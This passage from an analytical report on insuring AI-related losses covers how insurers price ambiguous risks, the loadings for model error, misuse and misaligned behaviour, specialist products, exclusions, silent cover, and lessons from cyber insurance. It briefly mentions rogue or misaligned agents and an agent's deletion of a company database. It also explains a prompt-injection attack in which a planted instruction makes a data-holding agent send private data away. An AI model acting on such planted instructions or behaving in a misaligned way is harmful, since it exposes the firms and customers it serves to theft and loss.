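The solvency standard can make a dangerous policy look cheap. If the yearly chance of the shock were 0.4% instead of 1%, the shock would fall outside the one-in-200-year loss. The required capital would drop to $17.5 million and the price before expenses to about $13,400, though the shock would still bankrupt the insurer. Nobody can tell a 0.4% chance from a 1% chance for an event that has never happened. An older American warning sign would also allow too little capital. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports that regulators looked more closely at companies whose premiums exceeded three times their surplus. An insurer collecting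 $15 million in premiums would need a surplus of only $5 million to avoid that scrutiny.

A large insurer or reinsurer can cut the cost of capital by using the same money to back several unrelated risks. Suppose it insures ten portfolios like this one, each exposed to a different shock. Two shocks would hit in the same year less than once in 200 years, so about $600 million would be enough for all ten. Holding that capital costs just under $5,000 a policy instead of $40,000. The saving disappears if all ten portfolios depend on the same model. The same capital can therefore back AI policies alongside hurricane and earthquake policies, but not alongside other insurers' AI policies.

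### What insurers charge for not knowing

The discussion so far assumes the insurer knows the chance of a loss. Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed insurance professionals on how much more they would charge when it is uncertain. They compared a probability on which all experts agree with an ambiguous one, where experts disagree widely around the same best estimate. An insurer that cared only about the average loss would charge the same for both.

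The figures for actuaries come from *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), an earlier study by Hogarth and Kunreuther in which 463 of the 1,165 actuaries contacted gave valid answers. One scenario was a warranty on 100,000 computer components that each cost $100 to repair. The table shows the median price as a multiple of the expected loss.

| Chance of a loss | Independent, known | Independent, ambiguous | All fail together, known | All fail together, ambiguous |
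|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each scenario, so the multiples are rough. But ambiguity clearly mattered most when losses were rare and would all happen at once. All six actuaries who refused to insure the risk had received an ambiguous version.

Underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price, reacted less strongly. In a survey that drew 171 questionnaires from 43 companies, they priced liability cover for an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a $1 million leak, an expected loss of $10,000. Their average price was about $17,500 when experts agreed on everything, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the chance, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too.

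Reinsurers showed the same pattern, but only 9% of them replied, so Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some. The interviews suggested that reinsurers would probably sell the cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that someone was withholding an important fact, or doubted the quality of the information. Both situations occur with AI, since experts disagree openly about how often agents will misbehave, and a developer may know about incidents that its insurer doesn't.

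The loadings can also compound. One actuary in the survey multiplied a $35,000 expected loss by 1.25 as a "conf factor", apparently short for confidence, and quoted $43,750. An underwriter who did not know this might add 50% to that quote for the same uncertainty, making the price almost 90% higher than the expected loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries should disclose their adjustments to underwriters.

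A later experiment found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 professionals at American insurers to price cover for 1,000 homes, with a $100,000 claim for each damaged home. Two modelling firms either agreed on a 1% chance of damage, agreed only on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, one giving 0.5% and the other 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher for the range and 30% higher for the disagreement than for the agreed 1%. The difference between 25% and 30% was not statistically significant.

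Some of the increase may not come from a dislike of ambiguity. An insurer that averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25% and charge 25% more than at 1%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found a significant effect, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250, which is 1.25% of $100,000. Median premiums were 50% to 92.5% higher under ambiguity, more than the 25% that averaging would explain.

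In the later experiment, the highest estimate was only four times the lowest. The range for AI is often much wider. The expert estimate of a misalignment claim, for example, could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction. The larger loadings from the earlier surveys are therefore probably a better guide for rare AI losses.

### A price for each kind of loss

Policies in the portfolio have a 2% chance of a claim. Model error contributes $7,000 of expected loss per policy, misuse $2,500 and misaligned behaviour $500. An insurer would add a different loading to each.

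Cover for model error needs the smallest loading, because the insurer can test the system. With a 25% loading, the average increase in the later experiment, this part of the cover costs $8,750.

For misuse, the main unknown is how often attackers will try. Suppose the insurer thinks serious attempts on each firm are equally likely to stay at 50 a year or rise to 150. The average is 100, twice the original figure, so the price doubles to $5,000. A cautious underwriter would add more, since this price reflects only the average of the insurer's own guesses. Selling six-month policies could reduce the loading, because the insurer could raise the price sooner if attacks increased.

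Misaligned behaviour resembles the table's most expensive case, a rare loss that might hit every policyholder at once. This part of the premium is ten times the expected loss, or $5,000. A shared failure with a 0.1% chance each year is rarer than the one-in-200-year standard, so regulators would not require insurers to hold capital for it, and the loading may be the only part of the premium that reflects it.

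Together, the three parts cost $18,750. With $1,300 added for capital and 30% of the premium going to expenses, the premium is about $28,600. That is almost twice the $16,100 it would be without loadings on the expected claims. Misaligned behaviour accounts for 5% of the expected claims but more than a quarter of the $18,750.

The share could grow as firms give agents more authority. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing because human safeguards are becoming less effective.

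Catastrophic misalignment differs because insurers have no defensible estimate of the expected loss to which they could add a loading. Suppose a developer wants $50 million of cover against it. The policy limit caps the payout but does not determine how likely it is. If the yearly chance of a full payout is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $50,000. At one in 100,000, it is $500. No claims record or test can show which figure is closer to the truth.

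The cost of capital widens the range of prices much further. If the insurer sets aside the whole $50 million, the capital costs $4 million a year, and the expected loss barely affects the price. If it relies on the solvency standard, it can set aside nothing, because both chances are well below one in 200. It could justify almost any price from $500 to $4 million, depending on how cautious it chose to be. An insurer may still quote a price, but that price reflects its own appetite for risk, and a buyer should not treat it as a measure of the danger.

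### Prices on the market

Because there are so few past claims, insurers that specialise in AI rely on other evidence. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, AIUC puts systems through thousands of simulated attacks, and Testudo uses data on AI lawsuits, which are still scarce. When AIUC launched, it said its prices reflect how safe a system is (Fortune, 2025).

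Such differences can be large in other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers' premiums have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off for excellent security. A 25% discount on the $16,100 premium would save a firm about $4,000, enough to persuade it to pay $3,000 for monitoring. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to base premiums on how much a firm uses its agent, so that light users stop subsidising heavy ones.

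Some uses of AI are not priced because insurers won't cover them. Armilla, for example, declines to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

Published prices are very rare. Vouch, which sells business insurance, tells AI companies to expect to pay more than other software companies with the same number of staff, but does not say how much. AgentInsured, an anonymous website, says there are no standard rates. It puts premiums for large firms with substantial agent programmes in the low to mid six figures for limits of €15 million or more. It gives no source and calls the figures illustrative, so they are weak evidence. Taken at face value, a premium of €100,000 to €500,000 for €15 million of cover is 0.7% to 3.3% of the limit. The portfolio's policy costs 3.2% of its limit without the shock and 15.7% with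 it.

If these prices are roughly right, the insurers probably aren't charging for a shared failure. They may have excluded it, thought it unlikely, or set their prices low to win customers. The comparison is loose, because a large policy usually costs less per dollar of cover than a small one.

### What firms say they would pay

The main evidence on demand is the Geneva Association's survey, which polled 100 respondents in each of six countries in February 2025. Jia and colleagues report that more than 90% of respondents saw a need for insurance against the risks of generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Over 70% of firms with more than 50 employees would pay that much, compared with under 40% of firms with up to 20 employees. Jia and colleagues attribute the lower figure to small firms' sensitivity to cost and belief that they face less risk.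 In a later article, *Insights*, the same researchers, Eling, Jia and Wang, warn that high premiums might deter smaller firms.

Jia and colleagues call the stated willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. The survey included only firms that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within three years, so it provides no evidence about firms that usually go without cover. Its sponsor is an association of insurers, which would like demand to be high.

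A bigger problem for pricing is that the 10% refers to a firm's current insurance costs. A firm that spends $50,000 a year on insurance would be offering an extra $5,000, less than a third of the $16,100 premium. A 10% increase would reach $16,100 only if the firm already spent $161,000, and $78,400 only if it spent $784,000. The question also included no policy limit or exclusions, so a respondent who agreed to pay 10% more might have imagined cover for every AI loss, including the common shock.

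People also answer hypothetical questions about insurance inconsistently. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that the wording of a choice led consumers to make hypothetical purchases that broke basic laws of probability. Professional buyers may be more careful, but they too were answering with no money at stake.

Many firms may also see little reason to spend $16,100 on a new policy because they think an existing one already covers them. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium-to-large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI risks. Some may be right, because many policies provide silent cover, meaning they neither name nor exclude AI losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent and call it largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's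 *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

A common economic model of a cautious buyer gives another estimate of what a firm would pay. It assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to the firm when its assets halve. A firm with $1 million in assets would then pay up to $19,600 for the $500,000 policy without the shock, so it would buy at $16,100 but not at $28,600. It would pay up to $28,900 for cover that included the shock, far less than $78,400. It might pay more if it disliked ambiguity as much as insurers do.

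In the same model, a firm with $5 million in assets could more easily absorb the loss, so it would pay no more than $11,100 for the policy without the shock and would keep the risk. But the survey found that larger firms were keener to buy. They may face losses above $500,000, or have clients and investors who insist on cover. A small firm may undervalue insurance because it underestimates the danger, or because it would go bankrupt before it paid a large claim in full.

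The Deloitte Center for Financial Services projects that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion a year worldwide by 2032, according to Newsmax. That is about a third of the nearly $15 billion that Munich Re estimates the cyber insurance market was worth in 2025, as quoted in Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. How much cover $4.8 billion would buy depends on the price per policy. It would pay for about 300,000 policies like the portfolio's at $16,100 each, or about 61,000 at $78,400.

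## Comparing the result with what insurers sell and exclude

Judged by the five tests, model error is the easiest of the three kinds of loss to insure, provided that firms don't all fail through one shared model. Misuse is harder because nobody can sample what attackers will try next, and misaligned behaviour is the hardest. This ranking depends partly on an invented portfolio, so it needs checking against researchers' published scores and the cover that insurers sell or refuse to sell.

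### The Geneva Association's scores

In October 2025, Jia and colleagues scored generative AI on all nine of Berliner's criteria. Green meant minimal challenges to insurability, yellow meant some challenges, and red meant a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. CSIS counted three red criteria, five yellow and one green. The table summarizes Jia and colleagues' reasons.

| Criterion | Mark | Main reason |
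|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Probably yellow | Without systematic validation, insurers can't tell whether failures occur at random |
| Maximum possible loss | Red | Faulty code could disrupt services on a large scale, and false information could spread for a long time |
| Average loss | Red | One incident can bring large fines and damage to a firm's reputation |
| Loss frequency | Probably green | Data are scarce now, but should be sufficient in the medium term |
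| Information asymmetry | Red | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how firms manage them |
| Premium | Yellow | Uncertainty raises the price, which smaller firms may not be able to afford |
| Cover limits | Yellow | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Yellow | Harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
| Legal restrictions | Yellow | The law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing |

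Jia and colleagues name the three worst criteria in their summary, and CSIS identifies four of the yellow ones in its discussion. Of the remaining two, randomness and loss frequency, one must be yellow and the other the only green. Loss frequency is more likely to be the green one, since Jia and colleagues expect it to improve and call randomness challenging. CSIS lists loss frequency among the failures in its key judgments, but names average loss instead in its detailed discussion.

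Jia and colleagues warn that the evaluation is "inherently subjective and open to interpretation". They accept that others may dispute whether a criterion should be rated yellow or red, and offer the table as a basis for discussion. CSIS is less cautious and concludes from the same table that AI does not yet pass the industry's test.

CSIS supports the red mark for average loss with a list of cases that it attributes to one kind of failure, an AI system confidently producing false content. The amounts are 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, $25 million for Arup, a $110 million claim against Google and a $1.5 billion settlement for Anthropic. But Arup's loss came from misuse, and Anthropic's settlement was about copyright. The other two amounts still differ enough to justify concern about the average loss from model error alone.

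A single score for all generative AI also hides differences that matter to an underwriter. The red mark for maximum loss suits a developer whose model could help criminals attack thousands of companies, but not the refund chatbot, which can give away at most $5 million a year. The information problem is also smaller for model error, because an insurer can test for it. Jia and colleagues similarly quote Frank Schmid, the chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, as saying that insurers can judge an application by how useful its predictions are, even if they don't understand how the system works inside.

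Jia and colleagues also say that AI losses can spread quickly across policyholders and affect many kinds of insurance at once. But their table lists a possible shared failure as only one of several reasons for the mark on maximum loss. A reader who looked only at the table's colours would miss the problem that raised the price of the example policy from $16,100 to $78,400.

Jia and colleagues consider older AI systems, which predict or classify within a narrow task such as forecasting a shop's stock needs, much easier to insure than generative AI. The older systems work within defined limits, so their failures are more predictable, it is clearer what should trigger a claim, and courts have precedents for who is liable. Generative AI creates new text, images and sound, so it can defame somebody or copy a protected work without anyone having foreseen it.

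They think generative AI falls furthest behind older AI on the market and societal criteria, although all three of its red marks are actuarial. Both can be true if older AI already had some actuarial problems, and Jia and colleagues say that insurers lack the skills and tools to validate AI systems in general.

A chatbot used only to answer refund questions doesn't quite belong with the older systems. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to their report, explains that a general-purpose language model can respond to a wide range of queries even when a firm uses it for one task, so an insurer can't anticipate every possible incident. A test on 1,000 refund questions provides no evidence about how the chatbot will respond to a customer who asks for medical advice.

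### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung and colleagues listed 55 threats, from prompt injection to biased decisions, and 26 insurance items. Fourteen of the items are AI products or endorsements (amendments that add or remove cover). Six are older kinds of policy, such as cyber and crime insurance, and six are sets of exclusions. Leung and colleagues coded all 1,430 combinations of a threat and an item.

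A combination is coded "affirmative" if an insurer's public materials name the threat or use words broad enough to include it. It is coded "silent" if the policy neither clearly covers the threat nor excludes it, so that a claim would depend on disputed wording. The other two codes are "excluded" and "no public position".

Leung and colleagues also set rules for doubtful cases. If a product page advertised cover for "hallucination", they coded the combination as affirmative without seeing the contract. If the only evidence was one report in the trade press, they coded it as silent. Three people coded each combination separately, using AI models to help find sources, then discussed their disagreements. Where doubt remained, they chose the more conservative code.

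They found that 243 combinations had affirmative cover, 127 were silent and 91 were excluded. The other 969 had no public position, often because the product had nothing to do with the threat. Affirmative cover made up 52.7% of the 461 combinations with a public position.

That percentage does not mean insurers cover half of AI risk. Leung and colleagues call it an upper bound because they coded advertising, not policy wording or paid claims. It also depends on the choice of items, since 14 of the 26 are AI products and only six are exclusions. A start-up's policy counts as much as a standard exclusion that any American insurer can adopt.

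Leung and colleagues counted that standard exclusion as ruling out only three threats, because they wanted clear public evidence for each one, but they expect it to rule out more in practice. If it ruled out 39, as many as the broadest exclusion in the study, the total would rise from 91 to 127 and the affirmative share would fall to 49%.

They also scored eight threats on six conditions adapted from Berliner. The table shows six of the eight, translated into words.

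| Threat | Random | Calculable | Independent | Largest loss limited | Affordable | No intent or moral hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Model drift | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Bias | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Met |
| Staff using unapproved AI | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Failed |
| An agent open to data theft | Partly | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Partly |
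| Foundation model concentration | Met | Partly | Failed | Failed | Failed | Met |

The first two rows agree with the tests on model error, and the last row agrees with the common shock calculation. Leung and colleagues argue that a premium covering the largest shared loss would be more than buyers would plausibly pay, and the $78,400 price supports their argument.

However, the scores are not fully independent of the market. Leung and colleagues score the covered threats as affordable partly because several insurers already quote prices for them, so a match between the scores and what insurers sell is partly built in. The full marks for model drift also look generous, since a vendor's update can shift error rates at many firms in the same month.

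The failing mark for staff use of unapproved AI is also debatable. Leung and colleagues treat it as a deliberate act by employees. But an employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot intends to save time, not to leak the contract, and the employer didn't want the leak either. For the employer, the leak is as accidental as theft by a bookkeeper, unless managers knew about the practice and ignored it.

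The table's fifth threat is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, read material from strangers, and send messages out. A stranger can then plant an instruction that makes the agent send the data away, which is a form of prompt injection. Leung and colleagues report that filters stop about 95% of known attack patterns. A firm facing 50 such attempts a year would still let two or three through. The dependable remedy is to remove one of the agent's three abilities, so Leung and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about an agent's design before offering cover. They found several products advertised as covering prompt injection, but none that appears to cost more when the agent's design is vulnerable to it.

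Neither set of scores covers misaligned behaviour separately. Jia and colleagues score generative AI as a whole, and Leung and colleagues include "rogue agents" among their 55 threats but not among the eight they score. Published scores are therefore least helpful for misalignment, the kind of loss that does worst on the five tests.

### What the AI policies promise

Insurers have chosen to cover different parts of the problem. The table shows what six products promise and how many of the 55 threats Leung and colleagues coded as affirmatively covered.

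| Product | What the insurer says it covers | Threats covered |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Hallucinations, copyright infringement and data leaks by AI agents | 44 |
| Coalition's AI endorsement | AI-related losses under a cyber policy | 41 |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages when a model performs badly | 30 |
| Testudo | AI liability of medium-sized firms | 22 |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems and agents | 16 |
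| Munich Re's aiSure | A system falling short of its promised performance | 12 |

Munich Re has the longest experience and the shortest list. Its guarantee is narrow enough that it can set the price by testing the system. It also sells cover that pays a firm for its own losses when a system fails, without a lawsuit. According to CSIS, Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. It charges by volume, limits what it will pay under each guarantee and requires regular reports, so it has a chance of noticing early if many customers' systems are getting worse.

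The longer lists come from products with broader wording. If a policy promises to pay for an "AI agent failure", Leung and colleagues count it as covering every threat that those words plausibly include. On this reading, five products cover rogue agents, one each from AIUC, Armilla, Testudo, Coalition and Apollo ibott. These insurers are apparently willing to cover misaligned behaviour although nobody can calculate how likely it is. They can do so because a policy limit caps each payment, and probably because they have sold few policies so far. The contract may also cover less than the product page promises.

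Policy terms can narrow cover in ways a buyer might not expect. AXA XL's endorsement, introduced in October 2024, pays for contaminated training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of laws such as the EU's AI Act. Jia and colleagues note that it applies mainly to companies that develop generative models, so a firm that only uses ChatGPT may have no cover. The Chinese insurer PICC is piloting a policy for AI-written content that infringes copyright, portrait rights or reputation rights. It pays only if the injured party first makes a formal claim during the policy period and the infringement resulted from negligence or error.

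Nine products cover copyright and similar infringement, making it one of the two most widely covered threats. Firms need insurance least for this threat, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to compensate customers who face such claims. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability for most other losses to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under those terms, if a firm in the portfolio of 1,000 pays $20,000 a year for its model and faces a $500,000 defamation claim, it can recover at most 4% of that from the vendor.

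### What insurers exclude

Most firms hold none of these products. They rely on general liability insurance, which pays mainly for injuries to other people and damage to their property, and on errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. American insurers often base these policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office. Since 1 January 2026, its general liability wording has included optional exclusions for claims arising out of generative AI.

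Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If shareholders sued a company's directors over a bad acquisition, and the complaint mentioned that managers had used an AI tool to value the target, the insurer could cite the exclusion even if the tool's valuation was correct. Leung and colleagues found that one of Berkley's exclusions removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats, more than any other exclusion they studied.

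CSIS cites a 23 April 2026 report by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, and CSIS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among them.

An insurer may choose not to use an exclusion that regulators have approved. AIG, for example, told regulators that claims involving generative AI would probably increase over time, but has said that it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Insurers also usually change terms at renewal, so an exclusion approved in the spring may not apply to a customer until the following year. The filings therefore show that many insurers want the option, but not how many firms have lost cover.

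Exclusions sometimes rest on weak evidence about the risk. Insurers of architects and engineers have begun to exclude AI-generated drawings, specifications and code from errors and omissions cover. Leung and colleagues report that these insurers cite hallucination rates of 20% to 33% and 58% to 88% from studies of legal and general-purpose AI. Those studies tested different tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often an engineer's software will get a beam wrong. An engineer would also normally check the drawing.

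### Silent cover in older policies

An insurer can have good reason to exclude a risk that passes the tests. Suppose the 1,000 firms hold ordinary professional liability policies with silent cover for AI. The insurer still expects $10 million of AI claims a year, but it set the premiums before the firms began using AI, so it has collected nothing for those claims. It can raise every premium by at least $10,000, which requires estimating the chance of a claim. Or it can exclude AI at the next renewal, which requires only adding a form to the policy. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. An exclusion by such an insurer shows that its old price was wrong, but it is little evidence of whether a specialist could insure the same firms.

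Lloyd's of London had a similar problem with cyber losses after the NotPetya attack of 2017, when property insurers faced claims for malware damage that their policies did not mention. By 2020 it required insurers to state whether their property policies covered such losses. Leung and colleagues think AI is following the same course, but with a harder question. An insurer has to decide whether AI caused the loss, was a tool somebody else used, was the product that failed, or was merely present.

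How much silent cover firms have is disputed. The insurer Chubb says AI multiplies existing risks, and expects many AI incidents to "present as familiar claims", such as fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice. But Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* also advises firms to check their policies for "exclusion drift", and CSIS lists Chubb among the insurers filing AI exclusions.

Kenneally's *Artificial Insurance* (2026) finds that even the most relevant cyber and technology liability policies leave firms exposed to significant AI-specific harms. *Insuring the AI age* (2025), by the broker WTW, matches most AI risks to an existing policy but finds a limitation in each. For example, cyber insurance covers a data breach caused by AI, but not if the data are the company's own secrets, and general liability doesn't cover bad advice that costs a customer only money.

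If WTW is right, the new standard exclusions remove less cover from the portfolio than they appear to. A chatbot that misstates a refund rule causes a purely financial loss, which a general liability policy wouldn't have covered anyway. The exclusion could make a real difference if an AI system sends a warehouse robot into a visitor and injures them. Firms whose AI might cause purely financial losses are more threatened by broad exclusions in errors and omissions policies, like Berkley's.

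CSIS describes a greater loss of cover, based on a table that Jia and colleagues adapted from the broker Aon. The table compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate insurance, and CSIS counts 13 combinations as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. It calls the table "the visualization of the retreat". But Aon's original dates from 2023, before the exclusions that CSIS describes. Many of the 90 gaps exist because the policy was never meant to cover that risk, as when employment insurance doesn't pay for a patent dispute. A firm needs only one suitable policy for each risk, so counting the unsuitable ones exaggerates the gap. Some insurers will also cover a risk labelled as excluded if the buyer arranges a customised addition.

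Silent policies are most dangerous when losses are not independent. Leung and colleagues found no product that protects an insurer or group of insurers when a foundation model's failure leads many policyholders to claim at once. But they coded AIUC's policy, Apollo ibott's policy and standard cyber insurance as silent on a single firm's claim after such a failure. If all 1,000 firms held silent policies from one insurer, that insurer could be exposed to the whole $500 million common shock without having intended to cover it.

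AI exposure may be building up in several departments of the same insurer, and an underwriter in one department would see only part of the total. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports WTW's finding that AI exposure is growing in general liability, professional indemnity, cyber, employment and directors' insurance, often under policies that do not mention AI.

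### Covered threats and recorded losses

One way to check whether insurers cover the right things is to compare their products with what has gone wrong. *Coverage Without Casualties?* (2026), a companion paper that Leung and colleagues summarise, matches the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. It finds little relation between how often a threat occurs and how many products cover it. Seven products affirmatively cover model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

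The absence of drift incidents is weak evidence that drift causes no losses. A system that drifts gets gradually worse while appearing to work, so there may be no single event for a journalist to report. Trout and colleagues observe that AI agents often fail silently in this way. A policy like Munich Re's pays on measured performance, so a claim doesn't require a public incident. Insurers may cover drift widely because they can measure it, even if the losses it causes are rare or small.

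Firms probably have more protection against deepfake fraud than the three products offer. A company robbed this way, as Arup was, would normally claim under crime or cyber insurance instead of an AI policy. John Farley of the broker Gallagher told Leader's Edge (2025) that many cyber insurers were adding statements that they cover incidents like Arup's.

However, a statement of this kind may cover only part of the loss. Coalition's deepfake endorsement, announced in December 2025, pays for the response to a fake, but Leung and colleagues warn that cover for the stolen money can depend on the wording of a crime policy. Insurers disagree about whether a message generated by AI counts as the "direct" communication that some crime policies require. A firm might therefore recover its investigators' fees but bear most of a $25 million loss.

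Other counts give a different mix of incidents. Cybernews found that 179 of 346 incidents in 2025 involved fake audio, video or images, according to TechRound, and that 107 of the 132 fraud cases relied on them. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, the largest category is errors and other weaknesses in AI systems, at 19.8%. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 18.2%, fraud and manipulation for 11.8%, and false or misleading information for 11.1%. The first and last of these four categories are the closest to model error and total 31%, while the other two are the closest to misuse and total 30%.

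In the portfolio, by contrast, model error causes 14 claims a year and misuse only five. *RiskNet* gives some reason to think the portfolio's misuse share is too low. But news reports include scams against private individuals, who hold no business insurance, and leave out a firm's unpublicized dispute with a customer over a chatbot's mistake. An insurer cannot convert either mix of causes into a claims rate.

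The same problem affects data on cyberattacks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sorted the incidents in a public cyber database by the kinds of loss that an AI agent might also cause. Of these incidents, 93.1% involved the exposure of private data or secrets and 26.6% involved a disruption to operations; some involved both. The paper uses this result to check that its categories are complete, not to estimate how often AI agents will lead to claims.

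Records of paid and refused claims would be much better evidence, but insurers have published very little. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any affirmative AI product. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years, and Munich Re does not publish its losses by product. Leung and colleagues also report that public accounts of PocketOS's deleted database mention neither an AI policy nor any response from an insurer.

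Refusals under the new exclusions are also hard to count. Trout and colleagues point out that many liability cases settle out of court and that lawsuits often end months or years after the incident. A claim that arose in the summer of 2026 may not produce a judgment on the wording until 2028 or later. Until then, neither a product page promising cover nor an exclusion removing it reliably shows what an insurer would pay.

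### Retreat or sorting

CSIS describes these changes as a retreat. It considers the specialist products too small to change this, because their limits fall far short of the lawsuits that AI companies already face. It also cites figures from Testudo, which sells the insurance, showing that lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few companies used the technology in 2021. But Wolfe Research, a financial research firm, also estimated that consumer lawsuits involving AI rose by 140% in 2025, to about 800.

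Leung and colleagues see insurers specializing in different types of AI risk. Munich Re concentrates on drift, Armilla and some Lloyd's insurers on hallucination, Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC on intellectual property, Apollo ibott on autonomous systems and Coalition on deepfakes. On this reading, an insurer that excludes hallucination has left it to a specialist. A single group may both exclude AI risks and cover them. CSIS lists Tokio Marine Holdings among the companies filing exclusions, while the group's subsidiary Tokio Marine Kiln sells cover for intellectual property claims that involve AI.

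The two readings describe different parts of the market. Large technology companies with good brokers have had a wider choice of AI cover since 2024, while a small firm that renews the same general policy every year may see only a new exclusion. If many small firms lose silent cover and few buy a specialist policy, the retreat will matter more than the growth in products. Knowing the share of renewed policies that contain an exclusion would help to settle this, but neither filings nor product pages include that figure.

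Leung and colleagues say their view would be weaker if early losses made specialists withdraw, if insurers used exclusions only for a few threats, or if a major loss led insurers back to broad cover. So far the evidence fits a market dividing in two. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI that year.

CSIS fears that firms will avoid AI if they can't insure it. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, told the Financial Times that legal liability had held back wider use at larger companies, according to PYMNTS, though his company sells AI cover. Past adoption is a poor guide to what firms will do after losing cover. A McKinsey survey cited by Jia and colleagues found that the share of organisations using generative AI in at least one part of their business rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2025, but this growth came before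 the standard exclusions took effect, while many firms believed their existing policies covered AI.

A firm that buys a specialist policy to replace the lost cover may still find a gap between its general and specialist policies. Suppose a customer alleges that the firm's AI system gave her bad advice, the firm says that an employee did, and the logs are missing. The general insurer could refuse the claim because the customer alleged the use of AI, and the specialist insurer could refuse it because nobody has shown that the AI made an error. Whether the firm is paid would depend on the wording of both policies and on which insurer has to prove the cause.

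## Changing the arrangement when a risk fails

A risk that fails one of the five tests doesn't suit an ordinary policy, in which one insurer pays every claim from its premiums and capital, but the loss can still be shared. Policyholders can keep part of it, companies in one industry can pay for each other's accidents, investors can cover losses in the worst years, and the state can pay losses above a fixed amount. Insurers and governments have already reworked cover in these ways for cyberattacks, terrorism and nuclear accidents.

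### Cyber insurance since 2015

Biener and colleagues found 994 cyber losses in a database of over 22,000 operational losses (losses from failed systems, staff or procedures) reported between 1971 and 2009. The average cyber loss was about $41 million but the median was under $2 million, so a few very large cases made up most of the cost. Other operational losses averaged more than twice as much, so Biener and colleagues did not see the size of cyber losses as a serious obstacle to insurance. They still concluded that correlated losses, information asymmetry and low cover limits were holding back a sustainable market.

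The market grew anyway. Munich Re estimated the worldwide market in 2025 at nearly $15 billion. If American policies make up half of that, American premiums have grown more than fivefold from $1.3 billion a year at the time of the study.

Cyber insurance grew but was not always profitable. American cyber insurers paid out less than half of their premiums in claims in 2019, but roughly 70% in 2020, as ransomware spread. After expenses, most of them had nothing left. They raised prices steeply, lowered coverage limits and refused to cover firms that lacked basic defences, and by 2022 claims were again below half of premiums.

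The tests predicted the sources of trouble in cyber insurance better than they predicted whether a market would exist. Insurers misjudged their policyholders' security, as cyber's mark on the information asymmetry test suggested they might. They survived because they sold one-year policies with modest limits and could change the terms quickly. The concern about dependent losses is still untested, because no cyber event has yet produced large claims under a big share of all policies at once. Cyber insurance is therefore an encouraging precedent for AI insurers on ordinary claims, but not on a failure that affects many policyholders at once.

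The cyber insurance market also had time to mature, which took about 20 years by CSIS's estimate. CSIS says underwriters learned most from the breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017, all later than the losses in the 2015 study. It also argues that cyber losses are easier to contain than AI losses, since a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. The CrowdStrike outage weakens this contrast.

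### Terrorism after September 2001

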